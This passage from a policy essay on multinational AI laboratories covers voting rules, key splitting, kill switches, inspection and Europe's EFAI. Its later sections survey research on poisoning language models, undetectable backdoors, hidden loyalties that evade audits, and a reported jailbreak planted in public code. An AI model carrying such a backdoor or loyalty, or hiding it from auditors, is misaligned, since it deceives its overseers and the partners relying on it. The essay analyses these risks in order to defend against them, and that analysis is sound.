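This reaches two-thirds when *c* is 0.22. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale, the United States would have about 67.5% of the votes and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The founders' rule would then be the allies' only protection, but it is missing from Forethought's draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that draft, the United States could choose the developer, release the weights or amend the treaty without any ally's support. This is probably an oversight, since Forethought says in its main proposal that the United States should face meaningful constraints on the most important decisions.

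### Nine pieces of a key

A vote is not much use to the allies if the United States can take the model. Forethought worries in particular that the United States might seize full control of the data centres after creating AGI. As a defence, Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody can decrypt them unless six of the nine agree. In a footnote to the newsletter version, it suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

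For example, suppose a secret number, 7, is to be split among three people so that any two can recover it. Somebody picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. The first person receives the line's height after one step (10), the second its height after two (13), and the third its height after three (16). Any two of them can draw a line through their points and follow it back to 7. A person who knows only the 10 cannot do this, because lines of every slope pass through that point and each leads back to a different number.

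To require six people instead of two, the method replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

The secret is *s*, the height of the curve at zero. The first founder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Six points determine the curve and therefore *s*, but five reveal nothing about *s*, because for every possible value of *s*, exactly one curve of this kind passes through all five. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a piece gives no hint about the secret. Each piece is as long as the secret itself, so engineers would normally encrypt the weights with a key and split only the key.

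Recovering the key would take six of the nine pieces, so the five English-speaking founders would also need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Those four could keep the weights locked by refusing together. The United States could block a vote to release the weights, but six of its eight allies could recover the key without it. It might well object to having no special position.

A bigger difficulty is that a computer needs the weights in decrypted form to run the model. Six governments might agree to unlock them for use in a data centre, but whoever controlled the machines there could then try to copy them. Training has the same problem from the start, because the developer's chips have to work on the weights continuously and change them at every step, so the governments could not reassemble a key each time.

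Splitting the key would therefore protect a stored model much better than a running one. It would stop one founder from taking a backup copy or secretly restarting a retired model. It would help far less in the case that Forethought worries about most, in which the United States takes over data centres where AGI is already running. Half of the project's computing power would be in the country. The plan says only that the project should divide the weights if this is technically feasible, and doesn't explain how to protect them during use. Protecting them then would require specialised hardware, or cryptography that can calculate with the weights while they stay hidden.

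### Switching off the machines

The kill switches are meant for the same emergency. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, wherever they were. Forethought doesn't specify whether one government could use a switch without the others. If it could, New Zealand could halt the project over an unrelated quarrel, or hackers could halt it by breaking into New Zealand's systems. Requiring several governments to agree would make misuse less likely but would also slow down a shutdown in an emergency.

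A switch stops only the machines it controls, so the allies would have to notice a takeover and act before somebody moved the weights to computers without one. The country taking over would also have guards, engineers and physical access to half of the equipment, and could try to disable the switches before the allies used them.

Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse such switches anyway, and mentions a milder alternative in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own. If those shares matched equity, the eight allies together could destroy 15% of the chips. Doing so would be expensive but wouldn't stop the United States from running the model.

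Forethought does consider covert steering, at least in its rules. Under the draft treaty, a major decision would set limits on the AI's guiding document that should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. But the founders could all vote for such a document and still receive a model that didn't follow it. The company that trained the model, probably an American one, would be in the best position to know, and the plan gives the other founders no separate way to check.

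### Belfield's objection to inviting a rival

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would also build AGI with allies, but would give them less power and exclude adversaries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in 2024 and released in July 2025, Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. CERN and the space station could include rivals because their work had few direct military uses. A rival inside a frontier AI project could take something of great strategic value.

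Belfield prefers to compare the project with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the costs and received different levels of access to the technology. The AI data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies would probably have no formal votes. Their influence would come from being able to complain and, if that failed, to leave and withdraw their funding.

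The personnel rules at secret government sites show why a rival would be much harder to include. Many of these sites employ only citizens and reject people with close relatives in a hostile country, because its government could threaten the relatives to pressure the employee. A joint laboratory with China could not apply these rules, because each government would see a large part of the staff as coming from a hostile country. Even allies carry some risk. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen.

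An allied project that kept rivals out would still have to decide who holds the weights. It could keep the model in one place and let members send it questions. It could also send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which Belfield compares to an enrichment plant supplying uranium to power stations under inspection. But copied weights would be harder to detect than diverted uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium to find out whether any is missing, whereas a licence holder that copies the weights still has the original.

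Belfield also discusses an earlier safeguard, multiparty control. Chips built for it would begin a training run only after every party had approved the job with a cryptographic signature. This would give each partner a veto and advance notice of training, which a share of a decryption key does not provide. The partners would still have to understand what they were signing.

Goldstein and Salib's view of leaks partly answers Belfield, since a rival has little reason to steal what it will receive anyway. They disagree more deeply about the value of being ahead. Belfield expects an allied project to have a clear lead, and thinks it could use the extra time to make AI safer. Goldstein and Salib think a clear lead might provoke the country behind to attack. Belfield accepts that excluded countries could feel threatened, and suggests showing them edited risk assessments and test results. These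 might persuade China that an American AI was unlikely to get out of control, but they would do much less to persuade it that the United States would never use that AI against China.

### Inspectors instead of a joint laboratory

Governments could also keep building AI separately and send inspectors to check on each other. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, alongside the allied project. It would set common rules, monitor whether countries enforced them, and eventually inspect data centres. Countries that did not join would not be allowed to import advanced chips.

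The checks need not expose much. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that takes too long to answer may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is calculating.

Inspection has a large advantage over a joint laboratory for states that fear each other, because no state has to give a rival its weights, data or training methods. Each country also relies on its own model, so there is no shared model in which a partner could plant a hidden behaviour. Governments would also not have to merge companies that have spent years competing.

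Hausenloy and colleagues reply that it is too late to evaluate a system after someone has built it. An AI might improve rapidly during training, so they want constant oversight and the power to stop a run at the first dangerous signs. This is a good objection to an agency that only tests finished models, but a weaker one to Belfield's plan, which would require developers to report large runs before starting them and have outside experts assess the risks in advance.

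Inspection also does not end the race. Even if inspectors confirmed that China's most powerful AI was safe, the United States would still face a powerful AI under Chinese control, the imbalance Goldstein and Salib want to prevent. A strong agency may also have less support than the nuclear comparison suggests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that countries lack a consensus on AI's risks comparable to their unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima, and that several overlapping institutions may govern AI instead of one.

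*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments stop short of building AI that surpasses people at every mental task. It argues that current training methods do not produce AI agents that people could trust not to disempower humanity. If that is right, using the same methods in a joint laboratory would not make them safe. The laboratory might have more time to find better methods, but only if nobody outside was racing it.

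That condition means most joint laboratories would also need inspectors. MAGIC depends on a worldwide ban, and Forethought's proposal would reward only countries that had verifiably kept to the training limit. Even OpenSeek's partners would each want to know whether the other was secretly running a larger laboratory. A joint laboratory could not keep a monopoly for long without something like an inspection agency, which could itself operate without the laboratory.

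### Lessons from virus laboratories

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, has proposed both an international joint laboratory and a separate agency that would set standards and monitor whether countries followed them. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI systems by risk. Countries would apply no international rules to low-risk systems and would license riskier ones under common standards. Only the joint laboratory could develop or run very high-risk AI, and nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed.

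Separating the laboratory from the agency would help partners who don't trust each other, because the people who built the model would not be the only ones judging whether it was safe. It would also give another group of officials a reason to ask for access to secret work.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) discusses in more detail how to run the laboratory. It uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists study the most dangerous viruses, as a precedent for operating rules and decision-making. It proposes security measures to prevent leaks and unauthorised access, and to protect research parameters, which a partner or thief could use to repeat the work elsewhere. It also proposes that the laboratory have contingency plans for detecting and responding to global security threats that advanced AI might create.

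Virus laboratories, with their sealed rooms, strict procedures and shared understanding that nothing should get out, are a helpful precedent for preventing accidents. But almost everyone who works in one wants to keep the virus in. In a joint AI laboratory, some staff might have orders from their own lab or state to take the weights out, and a dishonest partner might tamper with a model and then let it leave by the approved route.

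## The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a joint AI laboratory, in Paris on 2 December 2026, together with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The laboratory is supposed to practise open science, which normally means that researchers publish what they find. Partners have little reason to steal results that they can download, but they may still have reasons to tamper with them.

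### What the founders have announced

EFAI will be a non-profit research laboratory. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing and engineering than universities have, and it will go beyond large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists robotics and world models, which predict how a situation will develop, among the early priorities. But Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a laboratory for frontier models, due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. The difference matters for security because a finished frontier model is a far more attractive target for theft than early experiments.

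The project will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, apparently as part of that sum. They include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The member states also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public computers. (A GPU is the usual kind of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour.)

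EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form the EU created in 2022 for joint projects between member states. EFAI did not yet have approval at its launch, but the Commission has promised to speed up the process. Under the 2022 rules, member states must together hold a majority of the votes in an EDIC, however much money others contribute, so AMD and Schwarz Digits could not buy control of EFAI. The Commission normally has no vote but can veto decisions about activities that central EU programmes help to fund.

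The launch came later than planned. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January that the European Frontier AI Initiative, apparently the same project under an earlier name, would start in late March.

### Who will run it

Until the Commission approves the EDIC, its statutes have no legal force. Little is therefore public about control, and the statutes or later contracts will have to specify most of what a suspicious partner would want to know.

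| | Announced | Questions for the statutes and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Member states plan to give access to public machines | Which machines? Who administers them, and who can read the logs? |
| Data | The partners will pool it | Who may inspect it, and can a contributor take it back? |
| Models | Open science | Will EFAI release the weights, data and code, or only papers? How soon? |
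| Direction | An advisory committee | Who approves changes to a training run? What do the private partners get for their money? |

Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names one member of the advisory committee, Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. Advisers usually can't block a decision they have warned against.

The promise of "access" to public machines suggests that national computing centres would keep running them, with EFAI as a user. EFAI would then have several hosts, each able to copy or alter only the work on its own site, which is safer than having one host for everything. But a large training run might well stay at one centre for months, and that centre could copy or alter the whole run.

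### Dependency or weakness

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) made a detailed case for this kind of project a year before the launch. Hoos and Harack, cited earlier on joint laboratories and verification, are among its 29 authors. The paper discusses what it calls bridge powers, countries with plenty of researchers, data and chips, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%.

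They argue that a country without its own frontier models is vulnerable whether or not it uses foreign ones. If it adopts American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy its data, restrict the service, or keep the best models for itself. If it avoids them, its companies and armed forces may fall behind. Governments are especially exposed because a company can change suppliers, but citizens have no alternative to public services such as the tax office.

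In September 2026, a group of European economists, politicians and AI experts similarly warned that the EU risked becoming irreversibly dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

They already had an example of a government cutting off a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An ordinary customer could use another company's model during those nineteen days. A partner in a joint project would be worse off if the host's government gave such an order, because it would have put its money, data and staff's work into a model it could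 no longer use.

Abecassis and colleagues accept that using models whose weights are already public may be enough for many commercial purposes. But they expect governments to stop companies from releasing weights once the models become useful for making weapons, which would widen the gap between open and closed models.

### What pooling would achieve

The economic argument for sharing the training of a model is that training costs the same whether ten million people use the model or four hundred million. Running costs grow with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run of 2027 will cost $2.8 billion, or $400 million each for seven equal partners. They warn that such projections are unreliable, and a leading laboratory may carry out several large runs a year.

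They are also optimistic about finding staff. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California and does not want to leave.

The Blueprint recommends a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so that enough good researchers work side by side. Other centres could contribute computing power from a distance, though chips in one place still perform somewhat better. Some members will have no core facility of their own and will have to trust those that do.

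Trade secrets are harder to divide among the partners. AI companies mostly rely on them instead of patents, because a patent application has to explain the invention. Abecassis and colleagues want the partners' agreement to protect what each brings and to set terms for sharing what they develop together, including new secrets. The two may be difficult to tell apart in practice. For example, if an engineer on loan from a company fixes an unstable training run with a trick that the company has never published, the other partners' engineers learn the trick and will still know it when they return to their own employers.

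The Blueprint lets the founding members decide whether to release models openly, license them, or run them centrally, and assumes licensing for illustration. EFAI avoids many arguments about who owns a joint discovery by choosing open science. But a company that expects the laboratory to publish everything has a good reason to withhold its best methods.

### The danger of rented computers

Abecassis and colleagues would allow a partnership to start on rented chips, but want it to use as few computers as possible that are foreign-owned or located in non-member countries. One of their reasons is the risk of covert steering, in which a foreign provider inserts vulnerabilities or manipulates a model's behaviour. The provider could also fail to keep data and algorithms secure, or cut off access if relations between governments worsened. They add that better hardware security might eventually make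 it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access to the machines.

Their plan still relies in part on a foreign supplier. They acknowledge in their notes that enough computing power in practice means American GPUs, and that Europe would need to invest separately in chipmaking to change this.

### How far 100 million GPU-hours would go

A year has 8,760 hours, so EFAI's yearly allowance is equivalent to this many chips running without pause:

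100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400

That is a little under half of Jupiter, a German public supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs, and about 1% of the American total for October 2025, which Abecassis and colleagues put at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

To estimate what the chips could train, assume that they are H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data from each other. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the yearly total is:

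10⁸ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

This is more substantial than the 1% figure makes it seem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. EFAI could match that computing power by using most of a year's allowance on one model.

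It would be unwise for EFAI to use all its computing for one training run, because developers need a great deal of computing for experiments before they know what to train. If EFAI kept three-quarters for experiments, its largest run would use about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Newer chips would allow a larger run, since Nvidia's next generation performs more than twice as many operations per hour as the H100.

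Equal computing power alone would not produce an equal model. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which Anthropic does not share. EFAI would have to rediscover these methods, hire people who know them, or find different ones. Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for research. Still, Kaplan's estimate supports EFAI's bet on new research more than an attempt to copy the leaders.

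### Doubts about money and management

*Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026), written before EFAI's launch, argues that Brussels meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private money. The paper is about a different fund, but EFAI also relies on private partners for much of its opening budget. Their €800 million comes to €160 million a year, which is not much for a laboratory that has to compete with American companies for staff.

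In November 2026, 54 entrepreneurs and scientists, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, called for radically higher spending on AI in the next EU budget (Rzeczpospolita, *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI*, 2026). Computing plans have been slipping. Abecassis and colleagues expected five "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, to supply more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The EU only invited bids in July 2026, with about €1 billion committed towards a €30 billion scheme (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026).

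EFAI also has to share money and attention with similar programmes. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund one project that will train a frontier model. Germany has set aside €125 million for new European frontier laboratories, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). Several competing attempts might produce more good ideas than one, but they weaken the case for pooling.

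The think tank CFG was more hopeful about the design, but its *Frontier AI initiative* listed the project's mission, security, leadership, governance and sharing of resources as things the founders still had to get right. These include most of the factors that determine whether partners can trust each other.

### What openness protects against

If EFAI publishes its weights and methods, the partners can skip many of the precautions that a closed laboratory needs, much as CERN could. Three kinds of extraction would remain. A partner could use unpublished results to get a few months' head start on the others. It could also copy data that contributors had lent for training but not agreed to publish. Finally, staff could learn the visiting companies' secrets.

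Outsiders would also benefit. An American or Chinese company could legitimately use a published method with fifty times as many chips, even though the founders started EFAI to make Europe less dependent on such companies.

Openness may also be hard to keep up if EFAI succeeds. Abecassis and colleagues expect American and Chinese developers to come under pressure to keep dangerous models secret, and European developers would face the same pressure. If the seven governments decided that a model was too dangerous to release, its weights would be worth stealing, and the laboratory holding them would have no experience of protecting weights. Designing the security for that situation from the start would be much safer, even if it makes an open laboratory less pleasant to work in.

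Openness only partly protects against covert steering. When the weights are public, thousands of researchers can test the model, and they would probably find a crude bias. But they may never test the condition that activates a backdoor. Publishing the training data and code would help more, since outsiders could look for poisoned examples or retrain the model and compare the results. However, repeating EFAI's largest possible run would take a whole year's computing allowance, so in practice outsiders could repeat only the smaller ones. Openness also makes successful tampering more valuable. EFAI hopes to give rise to new companies, and if they built their products on a steered model, the hidden behaviour could spread to their customers.

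Publication also doesn't address the risks of relying on foreign chips. Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory* reports that AMD will supply the processors for two European public supercomputers, the LUMI AI Factory's machine and France's Alice Recoque. The founders have not said that EFAI's GPU-hours will come from either one. A chipmaker has far less opportunity to interfere than a cloud company, because it doesn't run the machines after selling them. But it writes the low-level software that operates its chips, and it controls the keys that can be used to verify what they are running. The US government can use export controls on chips as well as on models. It could hold EFAI back by refusing to license the next delivery, even if it left every machine already in Europe untouched.

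## Poisoned data and hidden loyalties

A partner can change how a shared model behaves by supplying only a tiny part of its training data. The clearest evidence comes from a 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in a model, and that planting one in a model twenty times larger took no more.

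### The 250-document study

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be more text than an attacker could practically supply, so large models seemed harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the larger models generally received more. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this ordinary text, aiming to make each model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the input and behave normally otherwise.

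To recognise gibberish automatically, the team measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gives the *N* tokens of a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *p*ₙ belongs to the last token

A perplexity of 20 means each token is about as unpredictable as a fair choice among 20 options. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the phrase meant the text was noticeably damaged. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the backdoor did not work with 100.

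The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but they worked about equally well in both. This is probably because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. The team saw the same pattern in post-training, when it trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

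A joint project therefore can't protect itself by limiting how much data each partner supplies. Suppose that a partner contributes 1% of the text for a model like the largest one in the study. Compared with the 250 documents, that is:

1% / 0.00016% ≈ 6,250 times as much text

Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their investment, but a partner's power to poison a model isn't proportional to its contribution. A partner that supplies 1% of the data may be nearly as dangerous as one that supplies half.

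Anthropic describes the study's backdoors as simple, with low-stakes effects, and a more complicated behaviour might take many more documents. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since found, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, that a backdoor planted in pre-training can survive clean post-training.

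### From backdoors to hidden loyalties

A partner would gain far more from a model that favoured its interests than from one that occasionally produced gibberish. According to *AI Integrity*, a general political bias would be the easiest kind of favouritism to find, because evaluators only have to ask many political questions. A backdoor can stay inactive through all the tests, and a model with a hidden loyalty could also adapt its behaviour to avoid detection.

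According to *AI Integrity*, whether poisoning produces a backdoor or a hidden loyalty depends mainly on the model's abilities. The same kind of poisoning that gives today's model a simple bias might lead a more capable one to plan on the attacker's behalf. This is a forecast, but it suggests that partners shouldn't relax their checks on data just because current models are bad at scheming.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places loyalties on a sliding scale rather than in separate categories, based on how often the loyalty is active and how freely the model chooses how to act on it. A model with the narrowest kind gives a single fixed answer under a single condition. With the broadest kind, the model looks for chances to help its favoured actor in every conversation and decides for itself how to take them. Researchers have built narrow versions, but it is an open question whether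 current methods can produce broad ones.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer biased a model deliberately. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. A partner caught steering a shared model could offer the same explanation. The other partners might not be able to disprove it from the model's behaviour alone, and would need to see how the model had been trained.

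### Why insiders matter more in post-training

Pre-training data comes largely from the public internet, where anyone can try to poison it. *AI Integrity* reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on this text, which let users bypass the model's safety rules. But an outsider can't be sure that such text will survive filtering or have the intended effect.

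Someone who works on post-training has much better odds of poisoning the data, because post-training data is mostly private and companies probably vet it less strictly. An insider can also study the filters and write examples that will pass them. *AI Integrity* identifies senior executives as a particular concern, since they can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need. But post-training datasets are smaller, and a crude backdoor leaves readable examples that a reviewer can find.

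In a joint project, every partner's staff are insiders. A single company can try to identify employees who secretly work for somebody else, but a joint laboratory would have many staff who openly work for another company or government, and it would have to let some of them handle the post-training data.

### A backdoor that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a model can sometimes plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. Their theorem concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

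If the bank has only black-box access, the company can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Unless the bank can forge a signature, it won't find any application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

With the weights and the training data, the bank might hope to do better. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it can't. Let *D* be any test that the bank could run in a reasonable time, and let *n* measure how strong the cryptography is. Then:

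|Pr[*D* flags a backdoored model] − Pr[*D* flags an honest model]| < *ε*(*n*)

Here *ε*(*n*) shrinks faster than any power of 1/*n* as *n* grows, so every feasible test flags honest models almost exactly as often as backdoored ones. Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

The models in this stronger result are very simple, as Quanta Magazine (2023) pointed out, and nobody has proved the same for today's language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to some networks with many layers, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell a backdoored network from a clean one. However, the first layer of these networks must consist of random numbers that training never changes, whereas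 language models normally train their first layer. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same.

Both results imply that even a perfect record of the data and code could fail to reveal cheating. A cheat can use the agreed data, follow the agreed training procedure, and rig only the random numbers that the procedure starts from. The partners would also have to know where those numbers came from.

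Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties could generate these numbers together. For example, each of three partners could write down a digit and seal it in an envelope. They then open the envelopes, add the digits and keep the last digit of the total. If the digits are 7, 4 and 5, the total is 16 and the result is 6. If even one partner chose at random, the result is random, whatever the other two had planned. Real systems use much longer numbers and replace the envelopes with cryptography.

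This would restrain a host that only supplies the computers, if the host could also prove that it ran the training correctly. Such proofs currently take much more computing than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the case of a company that also provides the expertise. That case is harder because a company that designs the training procedure has many more places to hide something than a host that only runs it.

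### What a data owner can't hide

A data owner who can only add poisoned examples is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted through the labels on training examples can't have this kind of secrecy. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs should trigger it. An auditor with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too complicated for the auditor to learn this way would also be too complicated for the model. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked well and resisted reconstruction.

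The proof assumes the auditor has the full weights and many inputs already labeled as triggers or non-triggers. The partners would probably get such inputs only after someone had seen the backdoor operate. The result is therefore encouraging for investigations after an incident, but it doesn't give the partners a way to find an unknown backdoor.

Another reply to the 2022 theorem is that partners may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start with a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of its sums wrong. To calculate 37 + 25, the user picks a random number, such as 11, and asks the program for 37 + 11 and 25 − 11. The user then asks it for the sum of the two answers, 48 + 14, and gets 62. The program never received the original question, so an error planted there would do no harm. Each of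 the three steps fails at most 15% of the time, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. The user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

This works because a simple rule connects different sums. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for several other kinds of simple function, but no such rule connects the correct summary of one treaty to the correct summaries of others. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds that when computing power is limited, defending against a backdoor is easier than learning the task from scratch, but impossible for models complex enough to contain obfuscated programs, which run normally but whose workings nobody can make out.

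### How much access auditors need

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would rate highly, even where that system was mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

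The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used software that breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. Only one team was in the restricted group, so the game can't show how much of the difference was due to access rather than skill or luck. It also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) similarly found that questioning a model rarely exposed a planted loyalty, but inspecting its training data did.

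Questioning has done better in a larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The behaviours included secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent used only ordinary chat, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to produce a wide variety of prompts.

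Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best questioning tools. This is some evidence against the prediction in *AI Integrity* that analysis of the weights will catch backdoors that questioning misses. However, the agent was fairly small, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. The best tool's advantage also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and it largely disappeared for the models that were hardest to audit. Even a successful run could include up to nine wrong guesses, and in a joint project each of those might be an accusation against a partner.

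In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor a different task, finding the exact trigger. They made about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor had the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Automated searches that tried to construct the trigger never succeeded. Testing a long list of candidate triggers worked wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the correct trigger on the list, and a real auditor might not think of it. Some poisoned models also became unusually easy to talk out of their safety rules in general, which is a useful warning sign.

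Partners in a joint project have an advantage over most auditors because they can start with a short list of actors the model might secretly serve. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends testing specific actors in situations where their interests are at stake, with matched comparisons. For example, testers could ask the model to assess the same trade dispute twice, swapping the names of the host's country and another country. A consistent difference between the answers would be suspicious, though it might only reflect how newspapers in the training data write about the two countries. A model that recognised the test could also behave impartially until it was over.

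### Inspecting the training data

Data inspection has succeeded in cases where questioning failed, but it is much harder with huge pre-training datasets. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches all 250 but also wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. It would flag a million clean documents, so reviewers would have to read about 4,000 flagged documents to find each poisoned one. Discarding everything the filter flags would take less work, but a stricter filter might remove enough good data to make the model worse.

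Filters also miss some poisoned text. *AI Integrity* considers a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. To get 250 poisoned documents through, an attacker would need to plant 250,000, which would still be only 0.00029% of the training text. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, which nobody has tested.

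Some poisoned data looks harmless. *AI Integrity* describes an attack in which an AI judge failed to identify the poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked. Inspecting the data is therefore a good defence against clumsy poisoning, but it is much less certain to stop a well-funded intelligence service. Inspection also requires reading the data, which partners may have encrypted to protect patients' privacy or keep secrets.

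The filters are another source of conflict. *AI Integrity* recommends keeping them secret, because an attacker who knows how they work can write data to get past them. It also suggests giving different stages of filtering to separate teams, so that no insider understands the whole process. In a joint project these teams could belong to different partners, but each partner would then have to trust filters it had never seen. The partners could test one another's filters by slipping in examples that any good filter should catch, a method *AI Integrity* also recommends.

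### Which records to share

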